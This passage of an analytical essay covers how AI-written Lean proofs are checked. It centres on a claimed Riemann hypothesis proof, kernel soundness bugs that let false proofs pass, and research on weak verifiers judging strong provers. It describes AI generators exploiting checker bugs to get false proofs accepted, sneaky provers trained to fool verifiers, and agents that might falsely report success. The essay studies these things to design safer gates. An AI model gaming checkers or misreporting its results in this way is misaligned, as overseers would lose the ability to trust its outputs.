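For numbers s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended it to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of those zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

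Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November in a four-page note. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 6 October. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, the breakthrough came on 15 November and the finished argument a day later. Alpöge published the proof as a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, without a conventional paper. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 20 months to finish it. Alpöge admits that the proof uses methods outside his field that he doesn't fully understand.

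### One day of checking

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published a guide to judging AI-written Lean proofs, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Its four tests are whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that exact statement, and whether the proof exploits a flaw in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared that Alpöge's proof passed all four. The most detailed log is *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Andrew Sutherland of MIT.

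Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without errors. Dozens of other people compiled the library and obtained the same proof file, and ENTER.CO reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine matched it byte for byte. Compiling a library this large takes an unusually powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile an earlier Claude project, a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

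The formal statement is one line of Mathlib that Alpöge and Claude did not write. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the human project that produced it. The line means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives zeta a placeholder value at 1. That value isn't zero, so excluding 1 doesn't change what the line means.

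A small slip in such a line can change its meaning. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip would be harmless in a gate, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If Mathlib's line also excluded every s with real part between 0 and 1, it would leave out all the zeros the hypothesis is about, and a proof of the line would be worthless.

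To check that the library proved Mathlib's version, volunteers wrote a "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without proving it. Two independent tools compared the statements in the challenge and the library, and they matched. Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files he used were identical to the official copies. Without that kind of comparison, a generator could weaken Mathlib's definition while keeping its name.

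Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. This check matters because an author can declare anything an axiom, including the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge's theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms:

- two statements that imply each other are equal;
- one can choose an element from any non-empty collection;
- related objects become equal in a quotient type.

The library's four other main theorems depend on the same three axioms. One extends the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Broader versions of the generalised Riemann hypothesis remain unproved.

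Lean source code can run programs while it compiles. Such code could in theory delete files, so Buzzard used a sandbox for the Fermat proof. It might also interfere with the checking, so the volunteers ran checkers on a plain-data export of the finished proof. The export takes up 61.6 gigabytes, or 7.7 compressed.

The table shows the main runs in Sutherland's log. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) supplies the status on 22 November.

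| Checker | Input | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| official kernel | compiled files, one at a time | accepted all 175,187 | finished on 20 November |
| official kernel | full export | still running on 22 November | – |
| nanoda | full export | accepted | 27 min 42 s, 80 threads |
| con-leche | full export | accepted | 3 min 15 s, 64 threads |
| lean4lean | compiled files, one at a time | accepted all 175,187 | finished on 20 November |

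Five files first exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it.

The search took 41 days, about 18,000 times as long as con-leche's check. The check cost about 17 cents, counting each thread as a processor and using the price assumed earlier of 5 cents per processor-hour. It needed about 50 gigabytes of memory, more than an ordinary laptop has.

### How far to trust the verdict

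Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. But it could also be wrong if Lean's logic were flawed. Checkers written by different people in different languages are unlikely to share a programming error, but they all apply the same logical rules. If those rules were inconsistent, even checkers without bugs could accept a proof of a false theorem.

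Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this concern. According to the communities' statement, each has a formal proof of its own soundness that assumes set theory. ENTER.CO wrongly says nanoda has one too. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), con-leche's author explains that he first tried to build a checker that would justify every step in set theory as it ran. This was too slow because the checker had to repeat the extra work for every proof, whereas its own soundness has to be proved only once. Users still have to trust set theory and the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program.

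The statement and Sutherland's log differ on two programs. The statement lists the official kernel and con-ron among the programs that accepted the export. In the log, the official kernel had not finished checking the export, and the con-ron version supplied with Lean declined the proof because it did not support one of the types used. Other volunteers may have run a newer con-ron or finished sooner. In any case, con-leche had accepted the whole proof.

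Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Anthropic made both the generator and the agent that ran the checkers. This would be a serious weakness with a less cooperative AI system, because an agent could report success even if the checks failed. But Sutherland published the export, its digital fingerprints and instructions for repeating the checks, and many people had already compiled the library themselves.

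Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* quotes Sutherland as putting the chance of a problem at "approximately zero". It also describes Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on that proof and were 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to check it by computer. Sutherland's confidence seems justified for the theorem as stated, and took a day to reach because the generator had already formalised the proof.

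### The de Bruijn factor

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary proof it formalises. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed one of the first languages for machine-checked mathematics in the 1960s. Around 2000 Freek Wiedijk measured the factor on compressed files, so that long names and repeated phrases would count for less, and got about four for several formalisations.

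A much larger example appeared in November 2026, when the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalised the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebra and geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* gives the length of the original as roughly 7,654 pages and that of the Lean version as about 16 million lines, or about 2,100 lines of code per page. If a page holds 45 lines, the Lean version is about 46 times as long as the original. Compressing both texts would probably lower that factor, so this doesn't show that AI systems write formal proofs ten times as long as people do.

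The factor also depends on what counts as the ordinary proof. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's 1995 papers on Fermat's Last Theorem total about 130 pages, so Claude's version would have 100,000 lines of Lean for each page. But the papers cite many results that Mathlib lacks, and a formal proof has to include those too.

The Riemann hypothesis had no ordinary proof to measure. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, but he has since said this figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. At the Stacks Project's ratio, 17.4 million lines of code would correspond to about 8,300 pages, but this is only a guess, and Alpöge expects much of the code to turn out to be unnecessary.

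### When many definitions have to be right

A reader who wants to know only whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can ignore nearly all of Alpöge's library, because the statement of the final theorem uses only Mathlib's definitions. The definitions the library introduces are abbreviations, so the theorem would still follow even if Claude gave one of them a misleading name or defined something other than what it intended.

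The Stacks Project has no single final statement. People will use its definitions and theorems to build new proofs, so each definition needs to mean what mathematicians expect. Suppose the library defined a "regular" space by conditions that no space can meet. Then "every regular space is finite" and "every regular space is infinite" would both have valid proofs, which the kernel would accept, because there would be no regular spaces to contradict either statement. Someone would notice the error once a later proof needed an example of a regular space, so the links between results provide some protection. They help much less when a definition is only slightly too narrow or too broad.

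Even a single theorem can depend on definitions that nobody has checked. Axiom has also announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that the statement needs, all in an AI-generated library. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

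That evidence only counts against definitions that are too narrow. The main part of the theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition left a real group out, the claim would be false and no proof would exist. But if a faulty definition let in objects that don't belong, the claim would become easier to prove, and a definition that covered every group would make it trivial.

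Software specifications are usually more like this example than like the Riemann hypothesis. To specify that a program never leaks private data, people must define the program's inputs, its users and what counts as a leak, and no community of experts has spent years vetting those definitions. The Riemann case shows that checkers can handle an enormous proof, but it is weak evidence that people can write an enormous specification correctly.

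### OpenAI's October manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. Buzzard's post says around 45 per cent came with Lean code, but also gives a count of 290, which is 40 per cent. In about 38 of those 290, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. The code at least states the main result in the remaining 250 or so, about a third of all the papers.

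One of the 38 papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that "already an impressive achievement", but it isn't the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. A gate that required only that a paper come with valid Lean code would still have accepted the claim to have proved the conjecture. To prevent this, the gate has to fix the statement to be proved before the generator supplies a proof, as the volunteers' challenge file did.

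Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formal checking catches such mistakes, because three papers picked at random from the 722 would have about a one-in-five chance of all lacking code. Buzzard adds that nobody has systematically tested many of the remaining Lean proofs, though he has no particular reason to expect failures.

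### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

After the release, Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quoted Brian Conrad of Stanford as calling it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who said that the question in mathematics is why something is true and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". Alpöge concedes part of the criticism, writing that the Lean code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

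Hales puts more weight on certainty. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), he writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. The two sides disagree about what mathematics is for, and both can hold their positions while trusting the checkers.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) distinguish theorems that were already secure from those in doubt. Nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so they expect Claude's 13-million-line proof to have little lasting value. In another project, on packing spheres in eight dimensions, mathematicians threw away AI-generated code because cleaning it up was more trouble than starting again. In September, by contrast, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The written proof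 was mostly incomprehensible, and it was the Lean version that convinced people the result was correct.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Riemann hypothesis, but a solution must first appear in a qualifying publication, wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved", according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). By then Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had circulated a draft explaining the proof's methods.

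People who try to explain the proof will have to be careful with its lemmas. Each one the kernel accepted is true as written in Lean, but its name and comments may describe something else. A mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma has to check the definitions behind it, but anyone relying only on the final theorem can skip them.

A gate can work without this understanding, but its users will find it harder to notice when a specification is wrong. People often discover such errors by reading a proof and noticing that it is suspiciously easy, or that it never uses an assumption that ought to matter, and they can't do this with 17 million lines. If the specification later changes, they also can't tell whether the old argument still works, so they have to ask the generator for a new one.

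## The failure record of proof checkers

Several programs accepted the Riemann proof, but proof checkers have also accepted false theorems. An error that lets a checker accept a false claim is called a soundness bug. One is usually enough to prove any claim, because everything follows from a contradiction. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, who first developed the proof assistant Isabelle, writes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. He adds that, for all he knows, "a new and monstrous bug" will turn up tomorrow.

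Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, on average, one critical bug a year had been found in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The pace rose once people began using AI systems to look for errors, and seven bugs came to light in Rocq's kernel in early 2026. At least one bug was also found in Lean that summer.

### Eight bugs in eight weeks

On 22 July the Lean developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean (2026), only hostile code running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such code already had cruder ways to fake a result.

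Three days later Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The apparent disproof had no missing steps, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda accepted it.

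In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces the false result to two unrelated bugs. The official kernel lacked a check on certain data type definitions, while nanoda had that check but lacked a different one. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug and a fix was available, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the kernel bug. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour later and released it the same day. Lean (2026) also advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models strong enough to find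 them had just become available.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean team search for more errors, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The release notes for version 4.33.0 list the resulting fixes (Lean, 2026), and those for version 4.34.0 describe three later discoveries (Lean, 2026).

| Release date | New soundness bugs fixed | Found by | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
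|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 1 | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | not reported |
| 28 July | 1 | Kumar, with AI assistance | yes, in an outdated version |
| 10 August | 3, and 1 possible | Selsam, with an OpenAI system | no |
| 14 September | 3 | Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | in one of the three cases |

A mathematician writing an honest proof would be very unlikely to run into any of these bugs. The September bugs, for example, need a deliberately constructed input. But an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs has an incentive to construct one. People searched Lean's kernel harder in 2026, so the table doesn't show that it got worse. Each fix removed a bug, though nobody knows how many remain.

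The Lean team added the Collatz exploit to the arena's tests and made the kernel recheck more of its own work. On 21 August it released a patch that further tightened the handling of data types, and it urged everyone on version 4.33.0 or earlier to upgrade (Lean, 2026). The team's online proof-checking service now runs nanoda by default and follows its updates daily.

Some people proposed restricting the language features that let users send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because a determined attacker can bypass the rest of Lean anyway, so the kernel has to catch bad definitions by itself.

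### The layers of a Lean check

In *Verifying leangoppa* (2023), the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein warned that malicious code anywhere in Lean or in his own files could spoil the verification of his Lean proofs. According to Lean's reference manual, the ordinary check in an editor protects against unfinished proofs and honest bugs in tactics, but not against malicious code in imported libraries.

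For proofs from someone who may be dishonest, Lean's manual recommends a tool called Comparator as the "gold standard". As with the Riemann proof, whose statement Comparator confirmed according to Xataka, the user writes a challenge file and the generator supplies a solution file with the proof. Lean's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

1. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, which restricts what the code can change, and exports the results as plain data.
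2. It confirms that every definition the statement uses is the same in both exports.
3. It rejects the solution if the proof uses an axiom that the user has not permitted.
4. It runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel, and through nanoda as well if the user has asked for that.

The user must not compile the solution beforehand, because the solution's code could alter the challenge file. The table lists everything that still has to work.

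| Layer | What has to be right | What removes or duplicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The formal statement means what people intended | Nothing. Comparator confirms only that the proof is of that statement |
| Axioms | The axioms and rules don't contradict each other | Comparator keeps out extra axioms. Some checkers' soundness proofs justify the standard ones from set theory |
| Parser | Text turns into the intended formal objects | A data-only export removes the source parser for the proof but not for the statement. Independent kernels read the export with their own code |
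| Kernel | It rejects every invalid step | Independent kernels duplicate it. A soundness proof can rule out errors in its code |
| Compiler, runtime and libraries | The kernel runs as its authors wrote it | Kernels in other languages duplicate most of this |
| Operating system | The sandbox holds and files stay unaltered | Checking the export on another system duplicates it |
| Hardware | The processor and memory work correctly | Checking on a different kind of machine duplicates it |

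These tools help least with the statement, because people still have to check the definitions behind it. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

The risk grows if the user lets the generator fill in part of the statement. Suppose the user asks for a statement S, intending it to be "true" or "false", and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when S is. The generator can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as S, which makes the proof trivial, and every kernel would be right to accept it. Comparator's documentation therefore says that something else, possibly a person, must always check solutions to such challenges.

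Errors below the kernel have already produced false proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The security company found the error while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. It was in the function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel. The proof needs an extra axiom that makes Lean trust compiled code, so a gate that permits only the three standard axioms would reject it.

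That restriction doesn't protect the kernel's own program. One of the September bugs was in the runtime, which manages memory for Lean programs and for the official kernel. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, it could lead to a proof of a contradiction. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected. Lean also began requiring version 6.3.0 or newer of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results.

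Soundness proofs for checkers don't usually cover the compiler or runtime. The proof for con-leche, for example, covers neither Lean's compiler nor its runtime. Lean Kernel Arena lists another checker, con-agua, which is written in x86-64 assembly and so needs an assembler but no compiler.

A partial soundness proof can also miss the part with the bug. lean4lean's unfinished proof doesn't cover inductive types, Lean's general method for defining data. The checker's code for those types had the same bug as the official kernel in July. De Moura notes that finishing the proof would have exposed it.

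### When two checkers are better than one

An article on the Riemann proof, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, reassures readers that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts a faulty proof with probability p. The probability that both accept it is

p × (probability that the second accepts, given that the first has).

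If two checkers each accept a faulty proof with probability p and their errors are independent, both accept it with probability p². With p = 1 per cent, both would accept one faulty proof in 10,000. If the second checker is a copy of the first, it makes the same errors, and the probability stays at p.

Most pairs of checkers have partly correlated errors. If each checker accepts a false proof with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is r, the probability that both accept it is p² + rp(1 − p). With p = 1 per cent and a correlation of only 0.1, this is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the probability for independent checkers. When p is small, even a weak correlation adds far more to this probability than p² does.

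Shared code is the most obvious cause of correlation. The design of lean4lean comes from the official C++ kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena says "it's not really an independent implementation". In July, a gate that required both to accept a proof would have been no better protected from the Collatz bug than a gate that used only one of them. Other checkers are derived from nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental copy that skips some comparisons to save time. The number of checkers in a gate therefore overstates the number of independent checks.

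Programmers working separately can also make the same mistake. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. People tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and Lean's kernels must all handle the same difficult parts of its logic.

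One of the September bugs fits this pattern. The official kernel failed to reject certain malformed expressions, and nanoda, which was written separately in Rust, also accepted the resulting false proof. The Lean developers believe that lean4lean did not have the bug. Lean4lean has closer ties to the official kernel and was the worse second checker in July, but if they are right, it would have been the more useful one here.

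### A generator that looks for bugs

Using p also assumes that faulty proofs arrive more or less at random. A checker gives the same verdict on the same file every time, so p depends on the submissions as much as on the checker. A generator that optimises for acceptance will search for the rare files that both checkers wrongly accept.

Suppose p is one in a thousand for each checker and their errors are independent. A generator that submits random faulty proofs needs about a million attempts before both checkers accept one. A generator that looks for bugs can search each checker separately, in about a thousand attempts each, and then try to combine the two bugs in one file. If that works, the search takes about 2,000 attempts plus the work of combining the bugs, so the second checker roughly doubles the effort of an attack instead of multiplying it by a thousand.

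Kumar's file combined two unrelated bugs in this way. A limit on submissions might not stop such a search, because the source code of both checkers is public. If the generator can run programs, it can test files on its own copies of the checkers and submit only the one that works.

De Moura's answer to kernel bugs is more kernels. A finished Lean proof is self-contained, so anyone can write a small program in any language to check it. Lean (2026) argues in slides from June that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. De Moura says the Collatz case supports this approach because the false proof needed two distinct bugs and would have failed against the current version of nanoda. In Selsam's first batch, too, nanoda caught every mistake. The Lean team now supports people who develop new kernels, look for bugs or work on soundness proofs.

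The objection is that a system able to find difficult proofs can use the same ability to find errors in checkers. De Moura largely accepts this premise. In a comment that Openwall (2026) reproduces, he predicted that such cases would keep happening, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." In September an OpenAI agent used one reported bug to produce two different false proofs, although nanoda caught both. If the generator is asked to prove something false, or something true but extremely hard, exploiting a bug may be the easiest way to get its output accepted.

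AI systems can also search for bugs for the defenders, as Selsam's did, and a kernel of a few thousand lines gives them much less code to search than most software does. But the defenders have to find every usable bug, while the generator needs only one in each checker. A search that finds nothing is most reassuring when the defenders' AI systems are at least as capable as the generator. The proposals for gating AI are meant to work even when the generator is far more capable than anything its users trust, and in that case such a search is weaker evidence that no usable bugs remain.

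When a checker may receive hostile files, a finished soundness proof is better evidence than another unverified kernel because it covers every possible input, including those the defenders would not think to try. The soundness proof must itself be checked by another checker, and it does not cover the compiler or hardware. But the author of the verified checker has no reason to submit a false soundness proof, and other people can examine the proof before the verified checker receives any hostile file. De Moura describes the Collatz error as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory. A full soundness proof rules out errors of that kind.

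For now, the record supports running Comparator with up-to-date versions of the official kernel and nanoda, preferably alongside a checker that has a soundness proof. The gate should release an output only if all of them accept it. Some correct proofs will fail, since even good checkers don't support every feature of Lean. The evidence doesn't justify multiplying the checkers' error rates to get a tiny probability of failure, because nobody has measured those rates against a generator that is trying to deceive the checkers, and twice in two months a false proof got past both of Lean's best-known kernels.

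The fast fix in July also depended on the claim being famous. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts experts who expect it to be wrong, and it still took three days to identify the bug. A false proof that an ordinary program never leaks data would attract far less attention. A gate can compensate a little by keeping every proof it has accepted and rechecking them all whenever a kernel bug is fixed. Rechecking would have exposed the Collatz file by the end of July, but it can't undo anything a program has already done.

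## Experiments: weak checkers judging strong provers

Lean's kernel can check a proof only after someone has stated the claim formally. A business plan, a summary or an ordinary written proof has no such statement, so the checker has to be a person or another AI model. A weaker checker may still be useful, because spotting a mistake in a solution can take less skill than writing the solution. Researchers have tested this by pairing a strong model, the prover, with a weaker one, the verifier.

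### Prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains two neural networks against each other. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns one whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong. Their incentives agree when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no", so the verifier should learn to rely only on messages from the prover that it can confirm.

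Whether the verifier can rely on the prover's messages depends on which of them commits to a strategy first. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit anything the messages reveal about the answer, so the prover does best to reveal nothing. If the verifier commits first, before either player has the question, the prover does best to send real evidence whenever there is some. Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria of this second version are exactly the sound and complete protocols. In their experiments, they trained the two networks in alternation, which doesn't guarantee such an equilibrium.

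In one task, each image was a 10 by 10 grid of red and blue squares containing a single plus sign, and the verifier had to identify the plus sign's colour. It could look at only part of the grid, so the prover told it where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept improving the prover, then optimised the prover's messages directly. On a scale where 1 means no false acceptances, the verifier scored 1.0 against the improved prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier that had trained with an always helpful prover scored 0 against both. But this task has an easy exact check, since the verifier only has to look at the place the prover names. The result shows that a network can learn such a check, but it doesn't show that harder questions have one.

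Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, moved the game to written solutions of school maths problems, using models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then learned to write solutions that the verifier would score highly, producing correct ones in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. Both kinds of solution went into the verifier's training data for the next round. In the main run, the verifier had been trained with a thousandth of the computation used to train the prover.

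The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one late example, two flatmates are splitting the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, when a gallon covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution adds up the areas correctly. Its only error is to give 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, which leads it to conclude that the flatmates need four gallons and pay $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need three gallons and pay $75 each.

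Kirchner and colleagues tested whether training against a small model also helps people judge solutions. They collected 15,983 judgements from 75 paid judges, who had 45 seconds per solution. The judges were faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to judge, but this evidence is much weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten judges who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

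### The price of legibility

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate of their provers, but its solutions grew longer and eventually made little sense to readers, and the judges made more mistakes in judging them. The prover from the game got far more solutions right than the starting model, and its solutions were just as easy to judge. The accuracy a prover loses by being trained to write readable solutions is called the legibility tax.

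Some of this legibility tax may be avoidable. In the experiment, the model used the same text to work out the answer and to justify it, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a separate model could write the justification. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) develops this idea with a fixed solver and a translator, which must reach the solver's answer but may justify it differently. The different justification doesn't make a gate less reliable, because a certificate only has to support the answer.

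The size of the verifier mattered too. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and produced weak provers with unreadable solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check a given prover. If so, this is a serious problem for using small models to screen the outputs of far more capable ones.

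### Answers with a proof for a fixed checker

A designer can also keep the checker fixed and train only the prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) does this with a model that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the model answers 6 for 30 and 42 and gives the numbers 3 and −2 as its proof. The checker confirms that 6 divides both inputs and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left side of that equation, and therefore 6, so no common divisor is larger than 6.

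They trained a small model, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With the model in the second row, a gate would hold back about 39 per cent of the correct answers but release no wrong ones, because no pair of numbers satisfies the checker when the answer is wrong. The gate's safety follows from this theorem about the checker, so the test on 1,000 pairs measures only how useful the model is.

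Amit and colleagues call the checker's guarantee worst-case and the model's average-case. An exact checker's error bound covers every wrong answer from every prover. The difference matters because users need to know about the particular answer they have. A learned verifier that gives the right verdict on 98 per cent of a test set may well accept a particular wrong answer every time it checks it. And if the generator starts to submit a different kind of answer, the 98 per cent may no longer apply.

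Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, tried to bring learned verifiers closer to that standard. They proved that when a prover and a verifier play a game scored by the verifier's worst errors, suitable equilibria of the game correspond to valid interactive proofs. But training normally reduces the average error over a set of examples. They showed that a low average error leads to a low worst-case error only when the problem is regular enough, which many problems are not.

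Their larger experiment used Python programs written for coding challenges. For each challenge, they took two human solutions and had a model insert a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which judged whether a program met its description. The best protocols, in which the verifier could question one or two provers over several rounds, improved accuracy by around 11 per cent over a verifier trained alone. Some of that gain may be due to a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone had come to reject too many programs, and changing the training method made it much more accurate.

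Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each trained system ten times on every test program and counted the programs the verifier got wrong all ten times. Most protocols reduced this number, and questioning two provers reduced it most. But some of these programs remained, and no amount of repetition would help with them. Hammond and Adam-Day say their methods should not count as a guarantee of safety.

### Debate with weak judges

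The theorems on debate assume ideal debaters, so experiments are needed to show whether real judges benefit. The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had human judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of task. Model judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without help.

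The judges in these experiments lacked information that the debaters could supply with verified quotations from the story. A gate's checker has a harder problem, because it can read the whole output but may not be able to understand it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues included tasks of that kind in a 2024 study. Hammond and Adam-Day report that Kenton's group found debate beat consultancy but gave only a limited benefit over letting the judge decide alone.

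In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They used Elo scores, as in chess, to rate models in four games, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. At a gap of 400 points, the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. They estimated that an overseer that far behind would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other games. These figures are extrapolations from games, but they are far too low for a checker that decides which outputs to accept.

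*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives more specific conditions for when debate helps, based on tests on code and logic tasks whose answers a program can verify. One model proposed an answer, a critic attacked it and a weaker model judged. Debate beat consultancy only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked the critic's points instead of merely summarising them. Debate had no effect in two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge did much less checking of its own after seeing the critique. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less computation.

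Which method works better can also depend on the judge's ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better with this procedure than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 to 4 per cent worse. A checker far weaker than the AI it checks might therefore do better with cooperating advisers than with debate. But if the advisers cooperate to deceive the judge, neither has a reason to expose the deception.

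According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent in one comparison but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9. The gain is barely statistically significant and the loss narrowly misses significance, so neither is strong evidence alone. Still, the title's claim fits the other evidence. People in these experiments often revise a wrong first opinion, while a weak model is more likely to be talked out of a right one.

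### Model graders of written proofs
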